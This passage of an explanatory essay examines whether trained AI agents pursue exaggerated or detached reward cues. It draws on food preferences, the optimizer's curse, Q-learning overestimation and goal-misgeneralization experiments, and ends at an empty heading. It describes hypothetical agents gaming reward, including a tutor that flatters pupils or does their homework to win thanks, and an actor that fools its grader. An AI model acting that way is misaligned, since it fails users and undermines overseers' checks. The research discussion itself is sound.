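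People's tastes also change as they learn what a food does to them. In many studies that secretly varied the energy density of food for fewer than about ten days, participants ate the same weight of food regardless. In longer studies, they partly compensated for the difference in energy. In *Trying Pemmican*, the writer Gwern describes eating bars of an old travel food made from dried meat and fat. The first bar did not impress him, but he enjoyed the next few more and more and began to look forward to them. He thinks it takes several exposures for the taste to become associated with the effect of the fat. A LessWrong commenter described the reverse. He gorged on sweets while trying to lose weight, felt terrible, and stopped wanting them. Frosting came to taste "like feeling tired and bad". These are two people's impressions, but they fit the results of the longer studies.

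An AI agent would not have these limits by default. Nothing in the setup gives the tutor that seeks warm thanks a second signal, like fullness, that would make further thanks unwelcome. It would have a bliss point only if training produced one, for instance because pupils who thanked the tutor in every message had usually stopped working, and the developers scored those sessions low. The human case shows that a preference for a cue can come with limits, and that these limits can be poorly suited to new conditions.

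### The alien's dish at a tasting

In November 2025 a blogger at Inkhaven, a blogging residency, served the alien's dish to other residents and staff. The blogger used rendered bear fat instead of raw to avoid parasites, and served it with local honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers. Around ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher, and one gave both ten out of ten. No one gave the bear fat less than seven. The average score was 8.5 for each.

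The six respondents were a very biased sample, as the blogger said, because they had chosen to eat bear fat and stayed to fill in a form. They compared a fresh, novel snack made with expensive honey to their memory of ice cream, and might not have kept choosing it once the novelty wore off. The survey therefore doesn't establish which food most people would prefer. It does show that some people can like the dish a great deal, which undermines any version of the story in which the alien's guess is absurd.

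Yudkowsky replied that the dish is not a popular treat in supermarkets. He suspected that some of his followers claimed to prefer it because they were determined to prove him wrong, or that they had never cared much for ice cream. But supermarket sales are a poor measure of taste, because they also depend on what a food costs to make and how it feels to eat a whole portion.

Commenters thought much of the difference arose because bears are more expensive to farm than cows. Bears are dangerous, hard to fence in and slow to breed. They also eat some meat, and each step up the food chain loses roughly nine tenths of the energy. Cows live on plants and can be milked without being killed. An alien who knew a little about farming could have ruled out bears for these reasons.

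Cost can't be the whole explanation, though. Lard and beef tallow are cheap, and honeyed lard isn't a popular frozen dessert either. The commenters argued that eating a bowl of pure fat is likely to make someone feel sick, while the fat in cream is already dispersed in water and easier to digest in quantity. One of them disagreed in part, having drunk 150 ml of olive oil over 45 minutes without trouble. Others mentioned foods closer to the alien's idea, such as maple-glazed bacon, which sells well, and an Alpine sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts.

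These explanations benefit from hindsight. Everyone in the discussion already knew that people had ended up preferring ice cream, and one participant asked whether anyone could make a similar prediction about a part of the evolved world they didn't yet know. The main defender of the digestion theory admitted that he had arrived at it only after learning what pure fat does to a stomach. He didn't think this counted against him, since an alien who really wanted to know would also experiment on people. That seems right as far as it goes. The alien fails mostly because it reasons from evolutionary history alone, without testing what people like to eat.

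### Two predictions that are easy to confuse

Ice cream has been used as an example for two claims: that an agent will want more of the cue it learned, and that nobody can predict what the agent will want. Yudkowsky's early posts on candy bars rely mainly on the first claim, and the alien story relies mainly on the second. The claims don't support each other. If people simply wanted as much sugar, fat and salt as possible, the alien could calculate which food they would like most, and honeyed bear fat would have been a good guess. Any evidence that the alien guessed wrong is therefore also evidence against the idea that people maximize those cues.

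One can defend the first claim by redefining the cue. Perhaps people maximize some combination of sweetness, fat, coldness and texture, and ice cream scores highest on it. But if we work out the combination only after seeing what people eat, the claim predicts nothing. To test the claim on an AI agent, a researcher would have to specify the cue in advance, offer more of it than in training and see whether the agent chooses the stronger version.

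The food evidence better supports a more moderate claim, that the alien could predict the general category, rich and sweet or salty food, but not the specific product. How much that helps depends on what one wants to prevent. A public health official who knows only that people will overeat some cheap, energy-dense food can already do something about it. Similarly, the tutor's developers might expect it to seek warm thanks without knowing whether it will set easy exercises, flatter students or do their homework for them. They could still check whether thanks rise while test scores stay flat. Their task is harder if they have also misidentified the category, as might happen if the tutor had learned to seek long conversations that happened to end in thanks.

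The tasting raised a related problem for the argument about powerful AI, which depends on an agent's wants becoming harder to predict once it can get whatever it likes. If people prefer honeyed bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, the alien's prediction would become more accurate as people gained power. The commenter who noticed this did not think it refuted the argument. He expected that, with enough technology, people would move past both foods to something stranger, such as meat from animals evolved for flavour or simulated meals with no food. This is possible, but nobody has such technology, and our experience with ice cream and bear fat can't confirm the forecast.

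### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the example for a different reason. He thinks people come to like ice cream through ordinary learning from reward. Evolution gave people reward circuits that fire when they taste sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. Companies profit from foods with this effect, so they make more of them.

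To see what has gone wrong in the analogy, Pope separates three levels that exist in both people and AI systems.

| What the level does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between neurons | Weights, the network's adjustable parameters |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

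Evolution mainly changes the top level by shaping the reward circuits, while gradient descent works on the middle level and changes the weights directly. Children do not inherit their parents' knowledge or habits, so our ancestors and modern people are different learners with different experiences. Our ancestors learned to hunt gazelle because that brought them reward, and modern people learn to buy ice cream for the same reason. This differs from training a single learner on gazelle and then testing it on ice cream.

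The difference matters because many worries about AI concern how a single trained system will behave in new situations. Pope expects behavior to differ more between two learners with different training data than it does in one learner whose surroundings change. If he is right, treating human evolution as "training" and modern life as "deployment" would make AI systems look less predictable than they are.

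Developers also have options that evolution lacked. They can choose the training data, decide which actions to reward, and intervene when the system begins to learn something bad. Evolution could not withhold reward from the first person who tasted ice cream. Pope argues that it also could not have aimed people's values at reproductive fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept, whereas an AI system will presumably have some concept of human values during training. He concludes from the ice cream example that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use a learned reward function whose details they do not know.

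### What the replies add

Several people in the same discussion replied that Pope had changed the subject. They were arguing that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced creatures who pursue other things, not that a person who enjoys ice cream has misunderstood his own reward. As an example of misgeneralization within a lifetime, one commenter described someone who learns to like licking cold things and then puts his tongue on a freezing metal pole. When someone enjoys ice cream, his reward circuits are working as built, and the mistake is that evolution built circuits that reward something other than reproductive success.

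Another commenter questioned whether AI training is so unlike evolution. A language model is trained at length, then adapts to whatever it reads in a conversation without any change to its weights. On this view, training corresponds to evolution and the conversation to a lifetime. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one network instead of selecting among a population, but it means Pope's three levels aren't the only way to match the stages of AI development to evolution and a lifetime.

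The same commenter agreed with Pope that an agent that does what it is rewarded for has not learned the wrong goal in the usual sense. He still expected developers to reward the wrong things, because they either choose a criterion that is easy to measure or fail to foresee what it will encourage. For example, they train language models to predict text largely because text is plentiful and easy to score, although they want useful answers. Another participant added that an agent that keeps learning in the outside world will meet situations its developers never reviewed. The developers, much like evolution, would then have set the reward mechanism but not each reward.

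One objector asked whether Pope was proposing to use the true reward function, which would assume the problem away. Pope answered that he was making no proposal and was only denying that ice cream illustrates a failure that matters for alignment. He seems right about one type of failure but too quick to dismiss the other, as two versions of the tutor show.

Suppose the tutor keeps learning after release. A pupil asks it to do his homework, it complies, he presses thumbs-up, and the update makes the tutor more likely to do homework for others. As in the ice cream case, the tutor is learning exactly the behavior that its reward reinforces, and the developers can in principle prevent this by changing the reward. But they have to notice that a thumbs-up no longer indicates that the pupil has learned something, and complaints from pupils won't alert them.

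Suppose the developers have frozen the tutor's weights, and that it never received a reward for doing homework in training. If it does homework anyway because it has come to seek thanks, that is goal misgeneralization, and correcting the reward for that kind of session can no longer change this version of the tutor. Pope has established that the ice cream example is almost no evidence of how often this happens, which removes much of the support the food analogy seemed to give. His critics have established that a reward that once accompanied the right outcome can stop doing so when new options appear, and that a learner will follow the reward.

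Pope's objection does not rule out all the animal evidence. Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched gull chicks had never been fed for pecking at anything like the rod, so they resemble the tutor with frozen weights more than people eating ice cream do. The strongest evidence for the prediction about AI would be an agent that has stopped learning, has never been rewarded for the exaggerated cue and, unlike the chicks, goes out of its way to get it.

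## How search and planning pick out exaggerated cues

Unlike the gull chicks, an agent that plans comes up with its own options. It estimates how good each would be and chooses the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates contain errors, the agent tends to choose an option it overrates, because overrating an option makes it more likely to have the highest estimate. This happens even if the agent's estimates are right on average.

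### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the algebra tutor is choosing among ten equally good ways to open a lesson, each with a true value of 0. The tutor's value function rates each one with a random error from the standard normal distribution, so the errors average 0 and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The tutor picks the opening with the highest rating. That rating is the largest of ten random draws, so it averages about 1.5, even though the opening is worth 0. If the tutor considers 100 openings that are all worth 0, the highest rating averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages about 3.2.

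*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and ranks them. In the paper's simplest case, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth 0, but the highest estimate is 0.85. The *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some miscalculated figures but kept the conclusion that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If one opening is much better than the rest, it usually ranks first because it is better.

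Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics before comparing them. In the simplest version, the agent moves each estimate towards the value it expects options to have on average, and moves less reliable estimates further. If options are worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, the agent multiplies the estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²).

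Suppose τ = 1 and the tutor is choosing between two lesson openings. It knows the first one well and rates it 1.5, with σ = 0.5. The second is strange, and the tutor rates it 3, with σ = 2. The adjusted ratings are 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the tutor now prefers the familiar opening. If σ were the same for both, the tutor would still choose the strange opening, but with more realistic expectations. The adjustment therefore protects the agent from bad choices only if the agent knows which of its estimates are unreliable.

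### When more search makes the choice worse

Because of the curse, the chosen option will, on average, be worth less than its rating, but it can still be a good one. Suppose the true values of the openings also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before. The top-rated of 100 openings has an average rating of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. With 1,000 openings, those figures rise to 4.6 and 2.3. Searching more widens the gap between rating and true value, but the tutor still gets a better opening.

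This changes when the errors are larger for some options than for others and the agent ignores the difference. Suppose the tutor has ten familiar openings, each worth 2, and rates them with small errors (standard deviation 0.2). It also considers some unfamiliar openings, each worth 0, and rates them with larger errors (standard deviation 1).

| Unfamiliar openings considered | Average rating of the best-looking unfamiliar one | Chance that the tutor picks an unfamiliar one | Average true value of its choice |
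|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 65% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | over 99% | 0.0 |

In this example, a tutor that searches more does worse. It usually picks a good familiar opening when it considers ten unfamiliar ones, but almost never does when it considers 1,000.

Learned value functions tend to have errors of this uneven kind. Training corrects them only on the situations and actions in the data. Elsewhere, their output depends on how the network happens to extend the pattern, as with the bell curves and the straight line in the pigeon example. Familiar options also tend to be few, while the number of unfamiliar plans grows exponentially with their length. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion ten-step plans, and nearly all of them will be missing from any training set. A search that follows the gradient, as in activation maximization,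 doesn't need to try many of them, because each update moves towards a higher rating.

Whether such a search ends at an exaggerated cue depends on the pattern of errors in the tutor's rating. If the rating keeps rising as thanks get warmer, the search will find ways to get very warm thanks. If the errors are irregular, the search may find an opening that gets a high rating for no reason a person could recognize. Both results would be overrated, but only the first would fit the prediction that agents pursue exaggerated cues.

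If the value function estimates future thumbs-ups, an overrated opening will bring fewer than expected, and the tutor will have failed by its own standard. But if the tutor has come to want warm thanks for their own sake, and gets them by setting problems the pupil can already solve, its rating was correct and it has failed only by the intended goal. In both cases, searching harder for highly rated options favours those whose rating exceeds what they achieve, measured by thumbs-ups in the first case and by the intended goal in the second. The same thing happens when developers optimize a language model too hard against a reward model that has learned to predict human ratings.

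### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and it has the optimizer's curse built into its update rule. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′, and updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

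The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the new situation. So the agent uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to judge how good that action is.

Suppose Q(s, a) is 0, the reward is 0, and the next situation offers ten actions that are all worth 0, with standard normal errors in the estimates. The highest estimate averages 1.54. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new Q(s, a) averages 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.54, or about 0.69. The true value is still 0, and the inflated estimate will feed into the updates for situations that lead to s.

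*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that errors from any source can cause overestimation. In one demonstration, ten actions had equal true values, and the researchers fitted a separate curve to each action's exact values in a few sampled situations. Although the samples contained no noise, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves that passed through every sample had larger errors between samples, and the overestimation got worse.

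Van Hasselt and colleagues then tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari video games and compared its predictions with the rewards it went on to collect. In the six games for which they plotted predictions, DQN's predictions ended up consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, the agent's scores dropped when it began. They point out that overestimation is harmless if it raises all values equally, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. To test whether it was harmful in practice, they changed the update so that the current network picks the next action and an older copy of the network evaluates it. This method, Double DQN, made the predictions more accurate and raised scores substantially in several games, which suggests that overestimation had caused some of the bad play.

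Ten years later, overestimation is smaller but persists. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, ran Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN uses an older copy of the network to evaluate the actions the current network picks, but the copy shares many of the current network's errors, so it is a poor check on them. Their method trains two value functions, and each evaluates the actions the other picks. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and played better than Double DQN in 47.

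Less overestimation did not always mean better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks, the agent often underestimated the value of its actions, and its overall score was 23 percent above Double DQN's. When the two value functions shared most of a network, the score was 31 percent above. An agent that overrates an action may try it and learn something useful. Trying the action also tends to correct the estimate, as long as the agent can still act and learn from the results.

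### Learning from fixed data

An agent that learns only from a record of past experience never gets that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, studied what happens then. They used an algorithm called DDPG, in which a value network rates actions and a second network, the policy, learns to output the action with the highest rating. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forwards. They trained the agent on three kinds of data:

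- all the experience from another agent's training run, in which they had added a lot of random noise to its actions to make the data more varied;
- the experience of another agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same data at the same time;
- a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task.

In all three settings, the agent that could not act for itself did much worse than the agent that supplied the data. The second setting gives the strongest evidence, because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. With the expert's data, the learner soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates then grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

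Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, in which the value function gives unrealistic values to combinations of situation and action that the data do not contain. These values can be too high or too low, but the policy learns to pick actions with high values, so it favours the overrated ones. The update rule then copies their inflated values back to earlier situations. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar problem on several Atari games, where existing algorithms that learned from fixed data did worse than the policy that had produced the data.

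This is good evidence that a learner can come to seek options only because it overrates them, but weaker evidence about exaggerated cues. Fujimoto and colleagues measured the robot's performance and its own estimates of that performance, which don't show whether the movements it preferred were stronger versions of movements that had worked before.

One remedy is to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a model to propose such actions, allowed small changes to them, and let the agent choose only among the results. For simple problems, with a finite number of situations and no randomness, they proved that a version of this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

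Another remedy is deliberate pessimism. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss:

α·(average Q of the actions that the current policy favours − average Q of the actions in the data).

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the ratings of favoured actions that are not in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the rest of the loss keeps the ratings of actions in the data steady, because it still makes the value function agree with the recorded rewards. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. Kumar and colleagues report that their agents often earned two to five times as much reward as those trained with earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of sources.

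Pessimism can also make an agent too cautious. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random behaviour on two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share grew, though some of that decline may come from having fewer expert examples. Pessimism also lowers ratings only for things the data do not cover. If the tutor's training data contained many flattering messages that earned thumbs-ups, a pessimistic value function would rate flattery highly, which would be correct by the training criterion.

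### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a strong optimizer's curse comes from a particular agent design, and that developers can avoid it. In that design, one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, scores them. The actor's only goal is a high score, so it gains as much from fooling the grader as from making a good plan. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of comparable intelligence.

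He illustrates this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first child cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. As he grows more capable, he searches his mental model of her for flaws and finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head makes the model return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child cares about working hard. He also judges plans, but he has no reason to choose one that merely gets a high rating, because carrying it out would not involve working hard.

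The second child's values also guide which plans he thinks about. If he expects that chatting about video games will distract him in class, he walks away from the conversation. Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds would similarly predict that some search methods are likely to turn up plans that trick it, and would avoid those methods because they would lead to fewer diamonds. He accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes. When a commenter imagined the second child reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, Turner agreed that this could happen, but distinguished falling for a bad plan from searching for one.

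Critics replied that the second child's values must also come from somewhere. If the mother's method of instilling them is slightly off, she may get a child who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He is choosing what he wants, without fooling himself. Similarly, if developers who want diamonds accidentally reward an agent for plans that produce pictures of diamonds, it may go on to make pictures. Another critic said that the conflict is still there but out of sight. What the developers see as an exploit of a badly specified goal may look to the agent like a clever new way to achieve it.

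Turner answered that a person's values do not have to be perfect. Two students who care about school for slightly different reasons, one for the grades and the other for the learning, will probably both do well. This is plausible for small differences in ordinary circumstances. The critics were worried about larger differences, and about agents with enough power to act on them.

Turner's argument does weaken the case that an agent would pursue options it overrates by its own standard. If the tutor wants its pupils to understand algebra, it has no reason to look for situations in which it would wrongly believe that they do. But the argument doesn't apply to options that are bad only by the developers' standard. A tutor that wants warm thanks will plan to set easy exercises if they get it more thanks, and this requires no error in its own evaluation.

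Turner also questioned whether real agents compare all possible plans. People usually think of a few plans and pick one, and he expects the errors among those few to be small. One critic replied that this depends on how the agent came up with them. If they resemble plans that people have tried before, there is some evidence of how they turn out. If a capable process selected them for what the agent values, most of the search happened before the final comparison.

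### Agents that search and policies that do not

Many trained systems never compare options when they act. A tutor whose policy only reacts to messages, for example, would not look for new ways to get warm thanks. But training can build the results of a search into such a policy. The policy in the Hopper experiment did not compare actions as the robot moved, but training had already shifted it towards actions that the value network overrated. Other methods adjust the policy using rewards it actually received, without maximizing a learned value function. They favour behaviour that earns reward in training, including behaviour the developers didn't intend. They don't specifically favour cues stronger than any the policy has met, because those cues have never led to reward. Training a policy only to imitate people is even less likely to make it seek them.

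Developers can also add search later. If a language model drafts 100 replies and a program sends the one that a scoring model rates highest, the system searches explicitly, even though the model that wrote the drafts does not. But the program can only pick a reply that the language model was likely enough to write. An agent that can revise a plan many times in response to the plan's score can move much further from its training examples.

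### What makes an agent more or less prone to this

According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main AI system is more likely to exploit a weaker "helper" that trains or checks it if the helper's output directly provides the training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system is pursuing a goal largely unrelated to the helper's output. It also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computing power it can spend on finding a flaw. For the tutor, this suggests that the test scores its developers use to check on it should not also serve as a reward or as a score for choosing between lessons.

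A more capable agent is therefore not always more prone to the effect. It depends largely on how the agent uses its ability. If it spends extra computation on rating a larger number of unfamiliar options with the same flawed value function, its choices can get worse, as they did in the table. If it works out the consequences of a few options more carefully, it may find that one of them is overrated. Researchers who trained an adversary to beat superhuman Go programs found that the programs were harder to exploit when they searched more. But Go has exact rules, so a program can look further ahead without making mistakes about what a move does to the board, while the tutor has no such rules for predicting how teenagers will react.

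Looking ahead also helps only if the agent cares about what it foresees. An AI tutor that wants pupils to do well on next month's test could predict that easy exercises won't prepare them. One that wants warm thanks would make the same prediction and set the exercises anyway. Its developers could limit it to lessons that teachers have already tried, which would give it fewer ways to sacrifice learning for thanks. But then it couldn't find better ways of teaching that no teacher has thought of, and they may have built a capable tutor because they hoped it would.

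## What agents do when offered detached or exaggerated cues

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers trained small networks to play simple video games, then changed the games and watched where the agents went. The agents were no longer learning, so they couldn't adapt when a cue stopped leading to reward, and whatever they pursued came from their training. These experiments provide good evidence that agents keep pursuing detached cues, but much less evidence about exaggerated cues, because researchers rarely gave an agent more of a cue than it had encountered in training.

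### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first of these experiments. Their agents saw only the game's pixels. A program generated the levels, usually 100,000 for training, so an agent could not do well by memorizing a few routes.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for touching a coin. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

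The researchers let the agent pass through the end wall to find out what it was heading for. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, continuing to the right. But its value function gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. So the policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to rate the end of the level highly. An agent that planned with this value function would have stopped at the wall, but this one used it only during training.

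The agent went beyond the wall, further right than it had been in training. One could call that position an exaggerated cue, but an agent that goes right wherever it can would also end up there, without preferring one position to another.

The agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found no such attraction, since the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, their agent went for it far more reliably.

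In a second game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, so that the corner was only an approximate guide. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

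The third game is the most similar to the candy bar. The agent explores a maze containing keys and locked chests. It earns reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it noticed a highly detached cue, the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

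*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake collects them somewhat earlier than is ideal but still opens chests, so it scores almost the same as an agent that values only chests. This is why training doesn't prevent the habit. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, at most three keys are useful, and collecting the other seven wastes time.

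The surplus keys were detached cues, because there was nothing left for them to open. It is less clear whether they were also an exaggerated cue. There were more keys relative to chests than in training, but each key looked the same as before, and an agent with a habit of walking to the next key would behave the same way. Showing that the agent prefers larger collections would require letting it choose between a room with ten keys and a room with fifteen, when it had never seen more than five in training.

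### Which part of the cue the agent learned

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. The test separated color from shape, which had always occurred together in training, much as ethologists showed a robin red feathers without the rest of the bird. Neither object was an exaggerated version of the yellow line.

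Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that whether agents favour colour or shape can depend on which colours they are offered. The original game shrinks the picture before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. To address this flaw, they redrew both objects. They also simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

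The explanation is that computers store each pixel's colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from either its red or its green values, and both methods work perfectly in training. When later offered a green line and a yellow gem, agents that relied on green favoured the line, while those that relied on red favoured the gem. The agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line on a black background, although some had no strong preference. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on.

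This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers could therefore test one agent thoroughly and still be surprised by the next one trained the same way. The winning colour in Bullock and Cliff's evolving patterns was similarly hard to predict.

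### Following a guide who is wrong

Shah and colleagues looked for detached cues in a wider range of tasks. In one, an agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route in case the bot disappeared. In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere.

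The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had never earned reward just for following, although the developers had also trained it to predict where its partner was. Its observations included its recent rewards, which gave it enough information to work out that it was visiting the wrong spheres, but it hadn't learned to abandon a guide in response. Similarly, an AI tutor might see its pupils' test scores fall and keep collecting their thanks, if it had never needed to change its approach when scores fell during training.

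Shah and colleagues also trained agents to move around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. An apple earned one point, and colliding with a monster lost one point unless the agent had a shield, which destroyed the monster. Shields earned nothing. Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and were then tested on episodes of 200 steps. Once these agents had destroyed the monsters, they kept picking up shields and collected fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and an outright preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, hardly differed from those trained on 200-step episodes.

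A language model made a related mistake without any reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then solved an expression. Asking questions had accompanied solving the problem in every example, and the model still asked a question first when an expression contained no unknowns, such as "What's 6?".

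| Experiment | What went with success before the test | Change in the test | What the agent did | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Moving right, towards the coin | Coin elsewhere | Ran to the right-hand end | Detached |
| Cheese maze | Top right corner | Cheese elsewhere | Went to the corner | Detached |
| Keys and chests | Picking up scarce keys | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys | Detached; more numerous, but individually no stronger |
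| Yellow line | Yellow colour and line shape | Yellow gem or red line | Usually chose the gem | Original cue split in two |
| Coloured spheres | Following a partner | Partner always wrong | Followed it anyway | Detached |
| Monsters and shields | Collecting shields | No monsters left | Kept collecting shields | Detached |

We can't tell from these results how often trained agents go wrong in this way. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The agent that followed the anti-expert is an exception, because they found it in a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

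### A cue inserted into the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied how one of the cheese-seeking agents represented its goal internally. Alex Turner, who made the argument about actors and graders, was a co-author. The agent had trained with cheese only in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went for the cheese roughly 71 percent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. The agent was therefore pursuing two cues, and which one it followed depended partly on how near the cheese was on the screen.

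About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze. In eleven of them, activation was high wherever the cheese was. When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 at a place of their choice, the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, although nothing on the screen had changed. It was harder to send the agent to places far from its usual route to the top right corner.

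The inserted signal is a detached cue, but there is little sign that it was stronger than real cheese. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the agent took each step on the direct path to a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven grids. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either. They had tried a range of values for the edit and kept the one that worked best, as Ross-Smith did with the dimensions of her rod. A graph of the agent's response at every value they tried would be more useful, because it would show whether the response levels off, falls or keeps rising as the value increases.

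### Testing a stronger cue

None of these game experiments gave an agent a direct choice between the strongest cue it saw in training and an even stronger one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied colour, but they set each colour value to either 0 or 255, so their lines differed in which colours they contained but not in how bright a given colour was.

Their simplified maze would still suit the missing experiment, since one agent takes only about 40 minutes to train on a graphics processor and a hundred would take under 70 hours.

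1. Train agents to reach a green line whose brightness varies between 100 and 150, and give the same reward at every brightness.
2. Train a second group the same way, but add an unrewarded line with a brightness of 80.
3. Stop all training and offer each agent two lines at equal distances, one at 150 and one at 200, then one at 200 and one at 250.
4. Offer pairs at the dim end as well, such as 100 and 50, to check whether the agent simply likes unfamiliar lines.
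5. Move the brighter line further away and measure how many extra steps the agent will take to reach it.

If the agents behaved like Hanson's pigeons, the second group would prefer lines somewhat brighter than any in training, but the preference would weaken as brightness rose further. If that group's response to brightness was linear, it would choose the brighter line every time. The first group had no dim line to avoid, and equal rewards gave it no reason to prefer one brightness to another, so a preference for extra brightness in the first group would come from the network itself.

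A brighter line is easier to see against a dark background, so the researchers would have to confirm that agents reach a dim line just as quickly when it is the only one. They would also have to account for agents sometimes walking over one object on the way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this happened about 20 percent of the time with an invisible object, so they counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

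Even a clear result would cover only an agent's choice between two lines that someone else had provided. To test whether an agent seeks out exaggerated cues, the researchers could add a switch that makes the line brighter without increasing the reward. If an agent had practised with the switch for some other purpose and then walked to it before going to the line, it would be making its own exaggerated cue.

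### Texts and images optimized to be liked

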